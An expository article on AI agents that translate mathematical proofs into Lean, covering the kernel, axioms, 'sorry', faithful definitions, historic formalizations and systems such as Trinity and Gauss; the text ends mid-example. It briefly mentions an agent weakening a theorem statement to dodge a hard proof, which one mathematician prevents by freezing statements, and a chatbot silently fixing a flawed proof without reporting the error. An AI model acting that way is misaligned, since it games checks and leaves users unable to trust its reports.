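# AI agents that translate research proofs into Lean, and what a checked proof lets people trust

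## What a formal proof is and what an autoformalizing agent does

Formalization means rewriting a mathematical statement or proof in a language that a computer can check step by step. Mathematicians have done this slowly by hand for decades. Since 2025, AI systems have taken over much of the labour, a process called autoformalization. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that it became practical in 2026, with an AI system reading a paper and writing a formal proof. This is attractive because people might then rely on a proof without following it, but how far they can do so depends on exactly what the computer checks.

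Most of this work uses Lean, a proof assistant that Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs. *The internals of Lean* (van Doorn, 2024) distinguishes proof assistants, which check a statement and proof supplied by the user, from automated theorem provers, which receive only the statement and have to search for a proof. Isabelle, Rocq and Mizar are also proof assistants, but Lean is the most popular among mathematicians.

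### Proofs for people and proofs for machines

A published proof is meant to convince experts, so it leaves out what they can fill in. A mathematician who needs to know that removing finitely many points leaves the plane connected will draw a picture, and nobody will ask for a formula for a path around the missing points. Students learn over the years which steps they may skip, mostly without written rules.

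*Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) restates the definition of a formal proof that David Hilbert gave about a century ago. A formal proof is a list of statements that ends with the theorem. Each statement B is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier statements, A and "A implies B". Checking the list takes no insight, so a machine can do it. But for any deep theorem the list would be impractically long to write, so proof assistants let the user write something much shorter, which the software expands.

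Lean can express the theorem that the sum of two even integers is even, along with its complete proof. On paper the proof takes one line. If a = m + m and b = n + n, then a + b = (m + n) + (m + n).

```lean
import Mathlib

-- STATEMENT
theorem sum_of_evens (a b : ℤ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  -- PROOF
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha             -- hm : a = m + m
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb             -- hn : b = n + n
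  use m + n                        -- left to show: a + b = m + n + (m + n)
  rw [hm, hn, add_add_add_comm]    -- the last name is a fact from Mathlib
```

Every Lean theorem has the same parts, which *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor) explains to mathematicians new to the language. The keyword `theorem` is followed by a name, then the variables and hypotheses in brackets. Here `ha` labels the hypothesis that a is even. A colon separates the hypotheses from the conclusion, `Even (a + b)`. Everything after `:=` is the proof, except for comments, which follow double dashes.

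The example takes two things from Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. One is the definition of `Even`: an integer a is even if some r satisfies a = r + r. The other is the theorem `add_add_add_comm`, by which (w + x) + (y + z) equals (w + y) + (x + z). No human author would bother to mention that. Lean needs it, or needs a command that can find it. (Mathlib also contains the whole theorem already, under the name `Even.add`, and a practised user would just cite it.)

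### The kernel, the axioms and "sorry"

Commands such as `obtain`, `use` and `rw` are tactics, small programs that build the actual proof. That proof is an expression in a minimal internal language, and a part of Lean called the kernel checks it. Lean is based on type theory, in which every object has a type. For example, the number 3 can have the type of integers. A statement is itself a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that the kernel checks a proof by working out the type of the finished expression and comparing it with the statement the user wrote. If the two agree, the kernel accepts the proof.

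So it makes no difference where the expression came from. If a faulty tactic builds an invalid expression, the kernel rejects it. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare this to a certificate in cryptography: a person, a tactic or an AI system may search for the proof, and a small checker inspects the result. This is why Lean code from an AI system can be useful even though AI systems make mistakes, and why the kernel is kept small. Outsiders can also write their own kernel, called an external checker, and run exported proofs through it. This is useful because Lean's kernel can have bugs too. In 2026, a soundness bug (an error that lets a checker accept a proof of something false) was found in Lean's kernel.

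Every chain of reasoning has to start somewhere, and mathematics in Lean normally starts from the rules of type theory plus three standard axioms:

- `propext` makes two statements equal whenever each implies the other, so that one can replace the other inside a larger formula.
- `Quot.sound` lets users glue objects together. Given a relation between objects, it makes related objects equal in a new type, and Mathlib builds the real numbers in this way.
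- `Classical.choice` picks an element out of any type that has one, without any recipe for finding it. Course notes from Lean Forward derive from it the law of excluded middle, by which every statement is either true or false. Ordinary proofs by contradiction need that law.

Users can add their own axioms, but Lean cannot check whether a new axiom is consistent with the old ones. Overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* (2025), an introduction for programmers, adds the axiom 2 = 3 and then proves that 2 + 2 = 6 with no error message. To guard against this, readers can use the command `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom a proof depends on, including those inherited from other theorems.

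The same command detects unfinished work. The word `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and Lean accepts it, with a warning, as a proof of any statement. This is useful for drafting. An author can state ten lemmas, put `sorry` under each, check that the main theorem follows from them and then fill the gaps one at a time. Using `sorry` invokes an axiom, `sorryAx`, which *Axioms*, a chapter of Lean's official reference manual, warns against leaving in finished proofs because it can prove anything. A theorem whose own proof looks complete may depend on a lemma that still contains `sorry`, and according to the manual the editor will still show check marks beside the theorem. In that case, `sorryAx` will appear in the theorem's list of axioms. A finished formalization contains no `sorry`, and for ordinary mathematics its list should show only the three standard axioms.

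### What the kernel certifies

When the kernel accepts a proof, it certifies that the conclusion follows from the definitions and axioms, but not that the definitions mean what a reader thinks they mean.

The theorem about even numbers can show the difference. Suppose that its author had not used Mathlib's definition but had typed a new one, and had slipped:

```lean
def Even' (a : ℤ) : Prop := ∃ r, a = r
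```

This defines a to be "even" if some r equals a, which is true of every integer, including 7. The theorem that the sum of two "even" numbers is "even" still has a valid proof, an even shorter one, and the kernel will accept it, but the theorem is no longer about even numbers.

A formal statement or definition is faithful if it means what the original mathematics meant, and only someone who knows what the original meant can judge this. Because the kernel checks the proof, that person has much less to read. A reader of `sum_of_evens` must understand its statement and the definition of `Even`, but can ignore the four lines of proof. A long proof spares the reader much more work, at least when there are few definitions. Reading Lean is also much easier than writing it. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) estimates that the necessary training takes roughly 10 hours of class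 time. After that training Taylor, the self-described worst student in the course, could confidently check that AI systems had correctly stated the theorems of Taylor's own papers.

### Why Mathlib matters

Definitions rest on other definitions, and a reader who had to check all of them down to the axioms would never finish. The Mathlib library reduces this work by supplying shared definitions. Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started it in 2017. According to Hales, by October 2026 it held about 2.5 million lines of code, with nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors. Taylor gives the library as the main reason for using Lean, and says it covers most of undergraduate mathematics, a good part of graduate mathematics and some research topics.

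Human experts review what goes into Mathlib, so a statement that uses only Mathlib's definitions needs very little further checking. The library also saves work on proofs, since an author who needs the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality can cite it instead of proving it. When Mathlib lacks the needed definitions, a person or an AI system must first write them and prove basic facts about them, and readers then have more to check.

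### Translating statements, translating proofs and finding proofs

The word "autoformalization" covers jobs that differ in what the AI system receives and in how anyone can tell whether it succeeded.

Translating a statement means turning a sentence of ordinary mathematics into a formal statement, with no proof attached. Lean can confirm little more than that the result is well formed, so a false statement can still compile. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that fails to exclude zero. *Sage* (Zhang, 2026) lists subtler faults that also compile: a dropped hypothesis, a slightly altered bound, a condition that nothing can satisfy. Sage is an AI system that combines Lean's error messages with separate feedback on meaning. When allowed four attempts at each problem in Omni-MATH, a set of competition problems, it produced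 a translation that both compiled and kept the meaning for 73.3% of them, compared with 42.0% for an earlier model built for the task.

Translating a known proof starts with the formal statement already in place. The AI system receives a proof written for people and must produce one that Lean accepts. The test is mechanical and checks whether the code compiles without `sorry` or extra axioms. *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) contains 341 of these tasks, drawn from 24 advanced sources. Mathematicians with Lean experience wrote and audited each target statement, and the AI agents had to supply the proof along with any missing definitions and lemmas. An agent's success depended less on the field of mathematics than on its ability to build these missing pieces, as one would expect given the role of Mathlib.

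Passing the test shows that the theorem is true, but not that the original proof was right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a school-level example in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. They gave a chatbot a bad proof of this, which factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the argument in Lean. (At x = 0 that product is −1, while the polynomial is 1.) The chatbot found the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the error, and returned a correct Lean proof. In another trial, the human proof was fine, but the Lean proof took a different route. Such changes do no harm if a reader only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but an author who wants to check the written argument needs more than a successful compilation.

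Finding a new proof is a different task from translating one, since there is no written argument to follow. AI systems do this too, and Lean then checks their proofs. One recent example listed on Lean's website is a bound of 186 on gaps between primes, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra helped establish and which came with a Lean formalization.

The main subject here is the translation of known proofs, the task in most of the large projects of 2026. Translation can overlap with discovery, because the agent has to prove the steps that mathematicians skip with "it is easy to see", and this sometimes takes substantial mathematical work.

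### The agent's loop

An AI agent here is a language model that can edit files and run programs, including Lean. It reads the source, writes some Lean, compiles it, reads the error messages, revises and compiles again. Human learners work similarly. In *Lean 4 for mathematicians*, Alonso (2026) tells teachers to present the red error as information, not as a failure.

Suppose that an agent working on `sum_of_evens` writes `use m` where it should have written `use m + n`. Lean reports an unsolved goal:

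```lean
⊢ m + n + (m + n) = m + m
```

The symbol ⊢ marks the goal, which is what remains to be proved. This goal cannot be proved in general, but its left side shows the number the agent should have supplied, m + n. The agent changes one line and Lean accepts the proof. On a research paper, the agent repeats this cycle for many lemmas, often using `sorry` as a placeholder for those it has not reached. Errors do little harm because a wrong attempt fails to compile.

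An agent could avoid a hard proof by making the statement easier. Armstrong (2026), a mathematician at the Sorbonne, guards against this in *Autoformalization is now very easy* by freezing the important statements so that the agents proving them can't edit them. Armstrong leaves most of the writing to cheap models, which get about 80% of it right, and has stronger models repair the rest. Several of these write-and-repair loops run at once, and the biggest projects use teams of agents.

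### The de Bruijn factor

Formal proofs are long. The usual measure is the de Bruijn factor, the length of the formal text divided by the length of the informal text it translates. The name honours the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, who designed the early proof assistant Automath. (The "de Bruijn criterion" is something else, the principle that a proof assistant should hand its proofs to a small kernel for checking.)

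Armstrong's agents turned a 145-page paper into about 270,000 lines of Lean in some 36 hours. That is around 1,860 lines of Lean per page, or roughly 40 per printed line if a page holds about 45 lines. This ratio doesn't depend on the mathematics alone. Gaps in Mathlib raise it, because the formal text has to include the missing groundwork. Careless writing raises it too, and an AI agent can be wordier than would be practical for a person typing every line. As Liehr and colleagues point out, the quality of the code hardly matters for a one-off verification, so long as it compiles the intended theorem.

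## Formalization by hand and the first machine translations, 2005 to mid-2025

Until 2025, people wrote nearly every formal proof by hand, and a long one could take a team years. They did this because referees had been unable to settle whether a proof was correct, or because formalizing a hard theorem would force them to build a library that others could use.

### The four-colour, odd-order and Kepler theorems

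In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They went through about 10,000 cases by hand and about a billion colourings with computer programs. Few readers could check the cases, and it was hard to show that the programs did what the mathematics required. In 2005, Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research and Benjamin Werner completed a formal proof in Coq, the proof assistant now called Rocq. Gonthier told Knies in *Theorem Proof Gains Acclaim* that he did most of the work alone.

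*Foothills and cathedrals* (Gonthier, 2023), a set of slides, shows how the formal proof of the four colour theorem removed the need to trust a separate program. The theorem depends on a list of map fragments that are "reducible", which means roughly that one can always colour the fragment to match the map around it. Gonthier wrote a test for this inside Coq and proved, once, that any fragment passing the test is reducible. After that, the proof for each fragment was one line telling Coq to run the test, even for a fragment with 20 million cases. The written part of the argument needed work too, because the published version omits one lengthy step as "folklore" and a formal proof has to include it.

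Gonthier then led a team that formalized the odd-order theorem, which Walter Feit and John Thompson had proved in 1963 in 255 pages. A group is a system of reversible operations, such as the turns of a Rubik's Cube, and the theorem is that every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable, meaning that it breaks down into pieces of prime size. Gonthier wanted to learn how to build large formal theories that fit together, and his colleagues at first thought he had delusions of grandeur. The project took six years and ended in September 2012. Gonthier, Asperti and 13 co-authors described it in *A Machine-Checked Proof of the Odd Order Theorem*. Knies gives the formal proof's size as 170,000 lines, with 15,000 definitions and 4,300 theorems.

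According to Gonthier, the supporting library took four of the six years, and the 45,000-line proof itself took the other two. The definitions came to only 54 lines. Coq proofs do not run in Lean, and the first Lean proof of the theorem, which appeared on GitHub under the name yawara, dates from July 2026.

The Kepler conjecture, from 1611, is that no packing of equal balls fills a larger share of space than the usual pyramid of cannonballs, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof in 1998 that relied heavily on computer calculations. Twelve referees worked on it for years before quitting from exhaustion, and the full proof came out in 2006 without their complete certification. By then Hales had started a formal proof, partly out of frustration and partly, he admits in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2024), to bypass the referees. Groups in Munich,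 Hanoi and Pittsburgh finished it in 2014, using the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle. The formal proof had about 500,000 lines and took an estimated 20 work-years, or roughly 25,000 lines per person per year. One part of it, a set of nearly a thousand inequalities, takes about 5,000 hours of processor time to check.

The team put effort into making the formal statement easy to read. Let V be the set of centres of the balls, each of radius 1. The statement is that for every packing V there is a constant c such that, for every r ≥ 1, a container of radius r holds at most

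πr³/√18 + cr²

points of V. The container has r³ times the volume of one ball, so dividing by r³ gives the share of space that the balls fill, apart from those that stick out at the edge. That share is at most π/√18 + c/r. As r grows, the second term vanishes and leaves π/√18, about 0.74. Counting points in this way let the team leave the theory of volume out of the statement, so readers have fewer definitions to check.

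The team formalized a new version of the 1998 proof, which Hales had rewritten as a book. In most weeks, he found that improving the mathematics helped more than writing code. Hales, Adams and colleagues report in the official account, *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015), that the work corrected hundreds of small errors, and that the most significant one was in a step called the main estimate. They add that they cannot vouch for the original proof, since they did not formalize it.

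### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

Peter Scholze of the University of Bonn had doubts about one of his own proofs. He and Dustin Clausen were trying to replace topological spaces, the standard setting for studying continuity, with new objects called condensed sets. The plan depended on whether condensed sets could also support real functional analysis, which deals with spaces of functions and other infinite-dimensional spaces. In July 2019, Scholze proved that they could. According to Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math* (2021), he worked out the proof in one week, almost entirely in his head, and finished on the Friday despite a hangover because he feared he could not rebuild it all after the weekend.

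On 5 December 2020, Scholze asked in *liquid tensor experiment* for a formal proof of the theorem. He suspected that nobody else had dared to look at the details, and every study group he knew of had stopped before reaching this proof. Other mathematicians would cite the theorem without reading its proof, so a mistake could remain hidden. He also knew that he could be persuasive when wrong. He had twice received full marks for a wrong solution in selection exams for the International Mathematical Olympiad, and later his proof of a well-known conjecture had convinced some top mathematicians before a fatal mistake turned up. He wrote that being 99.9% sure was not enough for a theorem this important.

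Johan Commelin, a postdoctoral researcher in Freiburg who led the project, came up with the idea of the public appeal. He feared spending two years on the check only to hear that everybody already knew the result, because Scholze had proved it. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia, admits in *Various Math Items* that he thought the request was a clever plot to make other people work through the proof, since a computer check seemed very unlikely to succeed.

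Commelin first wrote the statement in Lean and then posted pieces of the proof on Zulip, the Lean community's discussion board. Volunteers took the pieces that suited them. Bhavik Mehta, a graduate student at Cambridge, spent a week on a lemma close to his own work in combinatorial geometry. Scholze was available to answer questions. At 1:10 a.m. on 29 May 2021, Commelin completed the part that worried Scholze most. That part had needed only minor corrections, but they were to the constants in the argument, and the proof might have failed if the right constants had been very different. *Verified Collaboration* (de Moura, 2025) quotes a comment in which Scholze called this exactly the kind of oversight he had been worried about.

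The rest took another year. Commelin (2022) announced in *blogpost* that the team had finished on 14 July 2022, and a volunteer counted 90,967 lines with 3,400 lemmas. About 15 people had contributed. Few of them can have understood the whole proof. Even the leader, Commelin (2022), says in *Breaking the one-mind-barrier* that his attempts to understand the paper version "all failed dramatically".

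They could manage this because they used `sorry` to divide the work. *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics* (Commelin and Topaz, 2023) gives an example. Many parts of the project needed the fact that condensed abelian groups form an "abelian category", a setting in which the standard tools of algebra work. Once the team had stated this in one line, with `sorry` in place of the proof, everyone could use those tools while somebody else split the missing proof into smaller claims for others to prove. Lean checked after every change that the pieces still fitted together, so a contributor had to understand only one claim and the few others it used.

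This way of working also simplified the mathematics. The proof used a complicated object called a Breen–Deligne resolution. When the team wrote down the properties they needed from it, they found a simpler object that could replace it.

The checked proof left open whether the Lean statement was faithful to the original theorem. The final statement takes up a few lines, but it depends on thousands of definitions, most of them in Mathlib. It asserts that certain groups, called Ext groups, are all zero, which would be trivial if every Ext group had been defined to be zero. The team therefore added five short files of examples in which the new definitions behave as a mathematician would expect. One of them proves that a particular Ext group is the group of integers modulo n, which is not zero when n is 2 or more. Commelin and Topaz compare this to identifying a duck by how it looks, swims and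 quacks. The examples are much quicker to read than the definitions, though they don't prove that the definitions are correct.

### Blueprints

The Kepler team called its rewritten proof a blueprint. They had made its chapters as independent as possible and cut long proofs into short lemmas so that many people could work at once. Patrick Massot wrote software for using such blueprints with Lean, and the Liquid Tensor Experiment used it. The organizers write out the whole proof in ordinary mathematics as a series of small statements. They link each statement to its formal counterpart in Lean and list the earlier statements that its proof uses. The software uses these lists to draw a dependency graph, showing which statements depend on which others. Volunteers can use the graph to find a statement that is still unproved and work on it.

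Terence Tao used this method in 2023 for the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which he had just proved with Timothy Gowers, Ben Green and Freddie Manners. The conjecture is about sets of strings of 0s and 1s, added digit by digit with 1 + 1 = 0. For such a set A, A + A is the set of all sums of two members of A. If A + A is at most K times as large as A, then A is close to being a subgroup, a set closed under addition. More exactly, A can be covered by at most 2K¹² shifted copies of some subgroup no larger than A.

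Tao had already taken part in Polymath, an earlier attempt to do mathematics in large groups online. According to Quanta Magazine, he wanted problems that could be split into simpler ones for people to work on in parallel, and he saw that the biggest challenge would be organizing the contributions and checking that they were all correct. The blueprint divides the proof into parts, and Lean checks each contribution. This let Tao and Yaël Dillies, who led the formalization with him, accept a proof of a lemma from someone they had never met, and that person did not have to read the rest of the paper.

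A formal proof is also easier to modify. Liao later improved the exponent from 12 to 11 by changing one constant in the argument from 1/9 to 1/8. An author who makes such a change on paper has to reread every step that might depend on it. In Lean, the author can change the number, recompile and see which lemmas fail. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, thinks formalizing this improvement would be quite easy with the project's code already in place.

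### Two projects begun in 2024

Blueprints encouraged mathematicians to plan larger projects. In 2024, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University and Tao started a project called Prime Number Theorem And, which aimed to prove the prime number theorem in Lean and go on to further results. The theorem describes how primes thin out: the number of primes up to x, divided by x/log x, tends to 1 as x grows. Kontorovich designed the blueprint, and software engineers worked through it slowly in a few free hours at weekends. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, the breakthrough came at a two-week workshop for 57 young researchers in New York in June 2025. In the second week, participants spent five eight-hour days on the remaining goals, and Kontorovich added the last step. The next target was the strong form of the theorem, which has a much better bound on the error. An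 AI agent helped to complete that proof in September.

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London chose to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n > 2. Anyone can check a formal statement of the theorem, but its proof from the 1990s draws on several advanced fields. Buzzard had a five-year grant of about £934,000, but *Formalize everything, now!* (Asher, 2026) notes that the grant was only meant to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s. Those older results would be assumptions until somebody formalized them too.

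Buzzard estimated that the full proof would need more than a million lines on top of Mathlib. At the Kepler team's pace, that would take over 40 work-years, although lines in different proof assistants are not strictly comparable. In 2026, Anthropic's model Claude produced a complete proof in 11 days.

### The first machine translations

The first language models to attempt formalization translated only statements. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tested Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, and Google's PaLM, neither of which had special training for the task. The prompt contained a few problems in English with their Isabelle translations, followed by a new problem to translate. There was little reason to expect success, since one of the largest libraries of formal mathematics would have made up less than 0.18% of Codex's training data.

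Wu and colleagues checked Codex's translations of 150 random school competition problems by hand and found 38 of them (25.3%) perfect. The most common failure was missing the formal name for a familiar idea. For a problem about a linear function, for example, Codex wrote `linear f`, as if Isabelle already had a suitable definition under that name. It translated the problem correctly after the researchers added an example to the prompt that explained what a line is. Codex also translated some harder problems correctly, including one from the 1987 International Mathematical Olympiad that asks for a proof that no function f on the non-negative integers satisfies f(f(n)) = n + 1987 for every n. The translation assumed that such a function exists and set a contradiction as the conclusion to prove.

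A tool that mistranslates three statements out of four is no use for checking mathematics, but Wu and colleagues used its translations to train a separate AI prover. They had the prover attempt the translated statements, then trained it on the proofs it found. Its success rate on miniF2F, a set of competition problems, rose from 29.6% to 35.2%. Mistranslations mattered less here, because a wrong translation can still be a provable statement to learn from.

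Three years later, in June 2025, Trinity, an AI system from the company Morph Labs, produced about 3,500 lines of Lean proving a bound due to N. G. de Bruijn, the designer of Automath. The bound relates to the abc conjecture, which is about positive whole numbers a, b and c with a + b = c and no common factor. The radical of abc, written rad(abc), is the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. It is usually larger than c, but for 1 + 8 = 9 it is only 2 × 3 = 6. According to the conjecture, for any ε > 0 only finitely many triples have rad(abc) < c^(1−ε). Trinity proved the weaker result that, for ε below 1/100, the number of such triples with a, b and c up to N is at most a constant times N^(2/3). There are on the order of N² triples in all, so these exceptions are very rare.

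Morph Labs' *The abc conjecture almost always* calls the formalization completely machine-generated. Trinity did write all the Lean code, which the company published unedited, including overlong lines and unused hypotheses, but the plan came from people. In *Autoformalization of the probabilistic abc-conjecture*, a Zulip thread opened by Srinivas (2025), Buzzard said that, as he understood it, the mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman had split the argument into many statements and listed which earlier ones each proof would use, without giving the proofs. When Trinity got stuck on a lemma, people added detail to the plan. Srinivas compared this to a Ouija board, where the people with their hands on the pointer may be steering it to the answer they want. Others replied that organizers also add detail for human volunteers who need it.

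Steering could not make Lean accept a false proof, but Trinity had also written the definitions, which needed a separate check. Mehta, by then an experienced formalizer, compared them with definitions that he and a colleague had written for the same problem before any AI system was involved. He used Lean to prove that the two sets agreed.

### Expectations in mid-2025

People who knew Lean well were impressed by Trinity but did not expect to use such a system soon. Jason Rute, in the same thread, guessed that it was far too expensive for a real user. A month earlier, de Moura, the creator of Lean, had described the AI assistants then in development as tools that suggest the next step or steps to a person working on a proof. Buzzard's grant still had years to run. Asher had called for an automatic formalizer in November 2024, and remembers that as a speculative position at a time when formalizing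 one serious theorem took people several years. But in September 2025, Kontorovich (2025) described how AI and formalization would change research mathematics, and warned that this vision would probably be obsolete almost as soon as it appeared.

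## The strong prime number theorem, September 2025

On 11 September 2025, Math Inc. announced that its AI agent, Gauss, had completed a Lean proof of the strong prime number theorem. Math Inc. was formerly Morph Labs, the company that developed Trinity. The new proof is about seven times as long as Trinity's, according to line counts from Math Inc. (2026). Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin had proved the theorem on paper in 1899, so nobody doubted it. People wanted to know how much of the formalization Gauss had done by itself, and whether anyone could build on the Lean proof.

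### The theorem

There are 78,498 primes below one million. The plain prime number theorem estimates the number of primes up to x as x/log x, where log is the natural logarithm. For x = 1,000,000 that gives about 72,382, which is 7.8% too low. The logarithmic integral, Li(x), is a better estimate. It is the integral from 2 to x of 1/log t, the approximate density of primes near t. At one million it is about 78,627, which is 129 too high.

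The plain theorem establishes that the ratio of the true count to either estimate approaches 1, but it sets no limit on how slowly. The strong form adds that limit by bounding the error.

The community project that Alex Kontorovich and Terence Tao started in 2024 states the bound with a function called ψ(x). To compute it, go through the powers of primes up to x and add log p for every power of a prime p. Up to 10 these are 2, 4, 8, 3, 9, 5 and 7, so ψ(10) = 3 log 2 + 2 log 3 + log 5 + log 7, or about 7.83. The weights make up for the thinning of the primes, so ψ(x) stays close to x itself. At one million it is about 999,587. In workshop slides, Kontorovich set out a weak target, the plain theorem, and two stronger ones:

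- Medium: |ψ(x) − x| ≤ C · x · exp(−c · (log x)^(1/10))
- Strong: |ψ(x) − x| ≤ C · x · exp(−c · (log x)^(1/2))

Here C and c are unspecified positive constants, and the bound holds for all large enough x. The two targets differ only in the exponent of log x, but the strong bound is much tighter for large x. For example, if x = 10^100 and C and c are both 1, the medium bound allows an error of 18% of x, while the strong bound allows about one part in four million.

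Gauss's proof was the first of the strong form in Lean, but Song and Yao (2024) had already published one in Isabelle, in *Prime Number Theorem with Remainder Term*. Their proof gives c the value 1/3653, which is so small that the exponential factor does not fall to one half until x has about 2.8 million digits. Mathematicians have far better constants on paper. A 2022 result that Tao (2026) quotes in *The integrated explicit analytic number theory network* has about 0.85 in place of 1/3653.

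### From the zeta function to the error bound

For s > 1, the zeta function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Every whole number splits into primes in exactly one way, so ζ(s) also equals the product, over all primes p, of 1/(1 − p^(−s)), which connects a sum over whole numbers to the primes. The function extends to all complex numbers s except s = 1, where it tends to infinity. The product implies that −ζ′(s)/ζ(s), where ζ′ is the derivative, is the sum of Λ(n)/n^s over all n. Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. So ψ(x) is the sum of Λ(n) for n up to x.

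The proof cuts the infinite sum off at x by using an integral along a vertical line in the complex plane. The integral of y^s/s, divided by 2πi, is 1 when y > 1 and 0 when y < 1. Setting y = x/n keeps the terms with n below x and removes the rest. This gives ψ(x) as the integral of −ζ′(s)/ζ(s) · x^s/s along a line slightly to the right of 1.

The size of x^s is x^σ, where σ is the real part of s, so moving the line to the left makes the integral smaller. Complex analysis allows this if one adds a term for each point the line crosses where the integrand blows up. At s = 1 that term is exactly x, the main part of ψ(x). Each zero of ζ would also contribute a term, because ζ is in the denominator. So the line can move left only within a region known to contain no zeros, and the remaining integral is the error.

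The exponent in the theorem comes from the width of that region. For the strong form, ζ(s) has no zeros with σ > 1 − c/log t, where t is the height of s above the real axis, so the region narrows as t grows. Suppose that the proof moves the line only up to some height T. Leaving out factors that matter less, there are two errors:

- The part of the line above T contributes about x divided by a power of T.
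- The part below T can move left to 1 − c/log T, where x^s has size x · exp(−c · log x/log T).

Raising T reduces the first error and increases the second. They balance when log T is about the square root of log x, and both are then x · exp(−c · (log x)^(1/2)) for some constant c. For the medium version, the community project used a narrower region, of width A/(log T)^9 for some constant A. The second error then becomes x · exp(−A · log x/(log T)^9), and the two errors balance at log T = (log x)^(1/10), which gives the exponent 1/10.

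(The integral does not converge absolutely, which would make several of these steps illegitimate. The project therefore softened the sharp cut-off at x. This costs a small extra error, which the proof can keep below the others.)

Why is there a region without zeros at all? The project's blueprint, *Prime Number Theorem And*, uses the product

F(σ) = ζ(σ)³ · ζ(σ + it)² · ζ(σ − it)² · ζ(σ + 2it) · ζ(σ − 2it)

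for σ > 1. Its logarithm is a sum of terms that each contain a factor (1 + 2 cos θ)², for various angles θ. These are never negative, so F(σ) is at least 1. Now suppose that ζ had a zero at 1 + it. By symmetry it would have another at 1 − it. As σ shrinks towards 1, the factor ζ(σ)³ grows like 1/(σ − 1)³, but the two squared factors together shrink at least as fast as (σ − 1)⁴, and the last two stay bounded. F(σ) would then shrink to 0, which is impossible.

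This argument excludes zeros on the line σ = 1. Excluding zeros slightly to the left of that line takes more work, because the proof must bound how fast ζ′/ζ can grow near the line.

### The missing complex analysis

Kontorovich considered complex analysis one of the least developed parts of Mathlib at the late undergraduate or early graduate level. The library did contain Green's theorem, which implies that the integral of a complex-differentiable function around a rectangle is zero. Kontorovich planned to do all the contour arguments with rectangles. That was enough for the medium version, but the strong one also needed a way to handle the zeros of ζ. The two options were Hadamard factorization, which writes a function as a product over all its zeros, and a local version that deals only with the zeros in a disc.

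The local version depends on the Borel–Carathéodory theorem, which Mathlib lacked. The theorem bounds a complex function when only its real part has a known bound. If f is complex-differentiable on a disc of radius R around 0, f(0) = 0, and the real part of f never exceeds M, then the absolute value of f is at most 2Mr/(R − r) on a smaller disc of radius r around 0. When r is half of R, this bound is 2M.

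The theorem is useful because the real part of log ζ is log |ζ|, and |ζ| is easy to bound from above. The theorem turns that bound into one on log ζ, and then on its derivative, ζ′/ζ. Because log ζ is undefined at the zeros of ζ, the proof first shows that the disc cannot contain many zeros, then divides them out. Near height t, ζ′/ζ equals a simple sum over the nearby zeros, with an error of at most a constant times log t. The same log t appears in the width of the zero-free region.

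### From January 2024 to September 2025

The community project began on 31 January 2024, and by 8 April its volunteers had proved the weak form, using a method that gives no bound on the error. Other proof assistants had had formal proofs of this form since 2005, but Mathlib had none, and Kontorovich wanted methods that would extend to the results on primes needed for Fermat's Last Theorem. The project then turned to a related theorem of Dirichlet about primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, … In October 2024, *Outstanding Tasks V6* (Kontorovich, 2024) still listed the remaining work on Dirichlet's theorem first and a return to the medium version second.

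The June 2025 workshop brought the medium version close to completion. In July, the Lean community's discussion board had a thread titled "MediumPNT is Done!" About six weeks after the last post in that thread, Math Inc. had formalized the strong form. In their talk abstract *Gauss*, Lichtman and Han (2025) describe this as completing the challenge that Kontorovich and Tao set in January 2024.

### What people supplied and what Gauss did

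According to Math Inc.'s code repository, *The strong Prime Number Theorem*, the formalization has over 25,000 lines, with about 1,100 theorems and definitions, and took three weeks. Gauss wrote the statements and proofs in four files, which cover complex analysis, the bounds on ζ′/ζ, facts about the zeta function and the zero-free region. Math Inc. adapted three more files from the community project, including the one for the final theorem. Auguste Poiroux explained in *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion* (2025), a public thread he opened on the day of the announcement, that the company had changed a few statements in these files, in particular the exponent, and used Gauss to repair the proofs. This is consistent with the mathematics, because once the wider zero-free region is proved, the last step is much the same as in the medium version, with a different choice of T.

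People wrote the blueprint, although language models supplied some of the informal proofs in it. Gauss worked mainly upwards from the statements that depend on no others. When it could not prove a statement, it returned an analysis of the failure. Sometimes it had mistranslated the statement into Lean, sometimes the step was too big, and sometimes the blueprint was wrong. A mathematician then corrected the blueprint or added intermediate statements. For example, Gauss needed a cluster of smaller lemmas to prove `I_is_antiderivative`, which states that a certain integral is an antiderivative. The community's blueprint deals with a similar point by mentioning the fundamental theorem of calculus. Gauss could manage larger steps towards the end of the project.

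Mistranslated lemmas caused trouble when they were true. Jason Rute, in the same thread, gave a toy example:

```lean
theorem half_less_than_one : 1/2 < 1 := by norm_num
```

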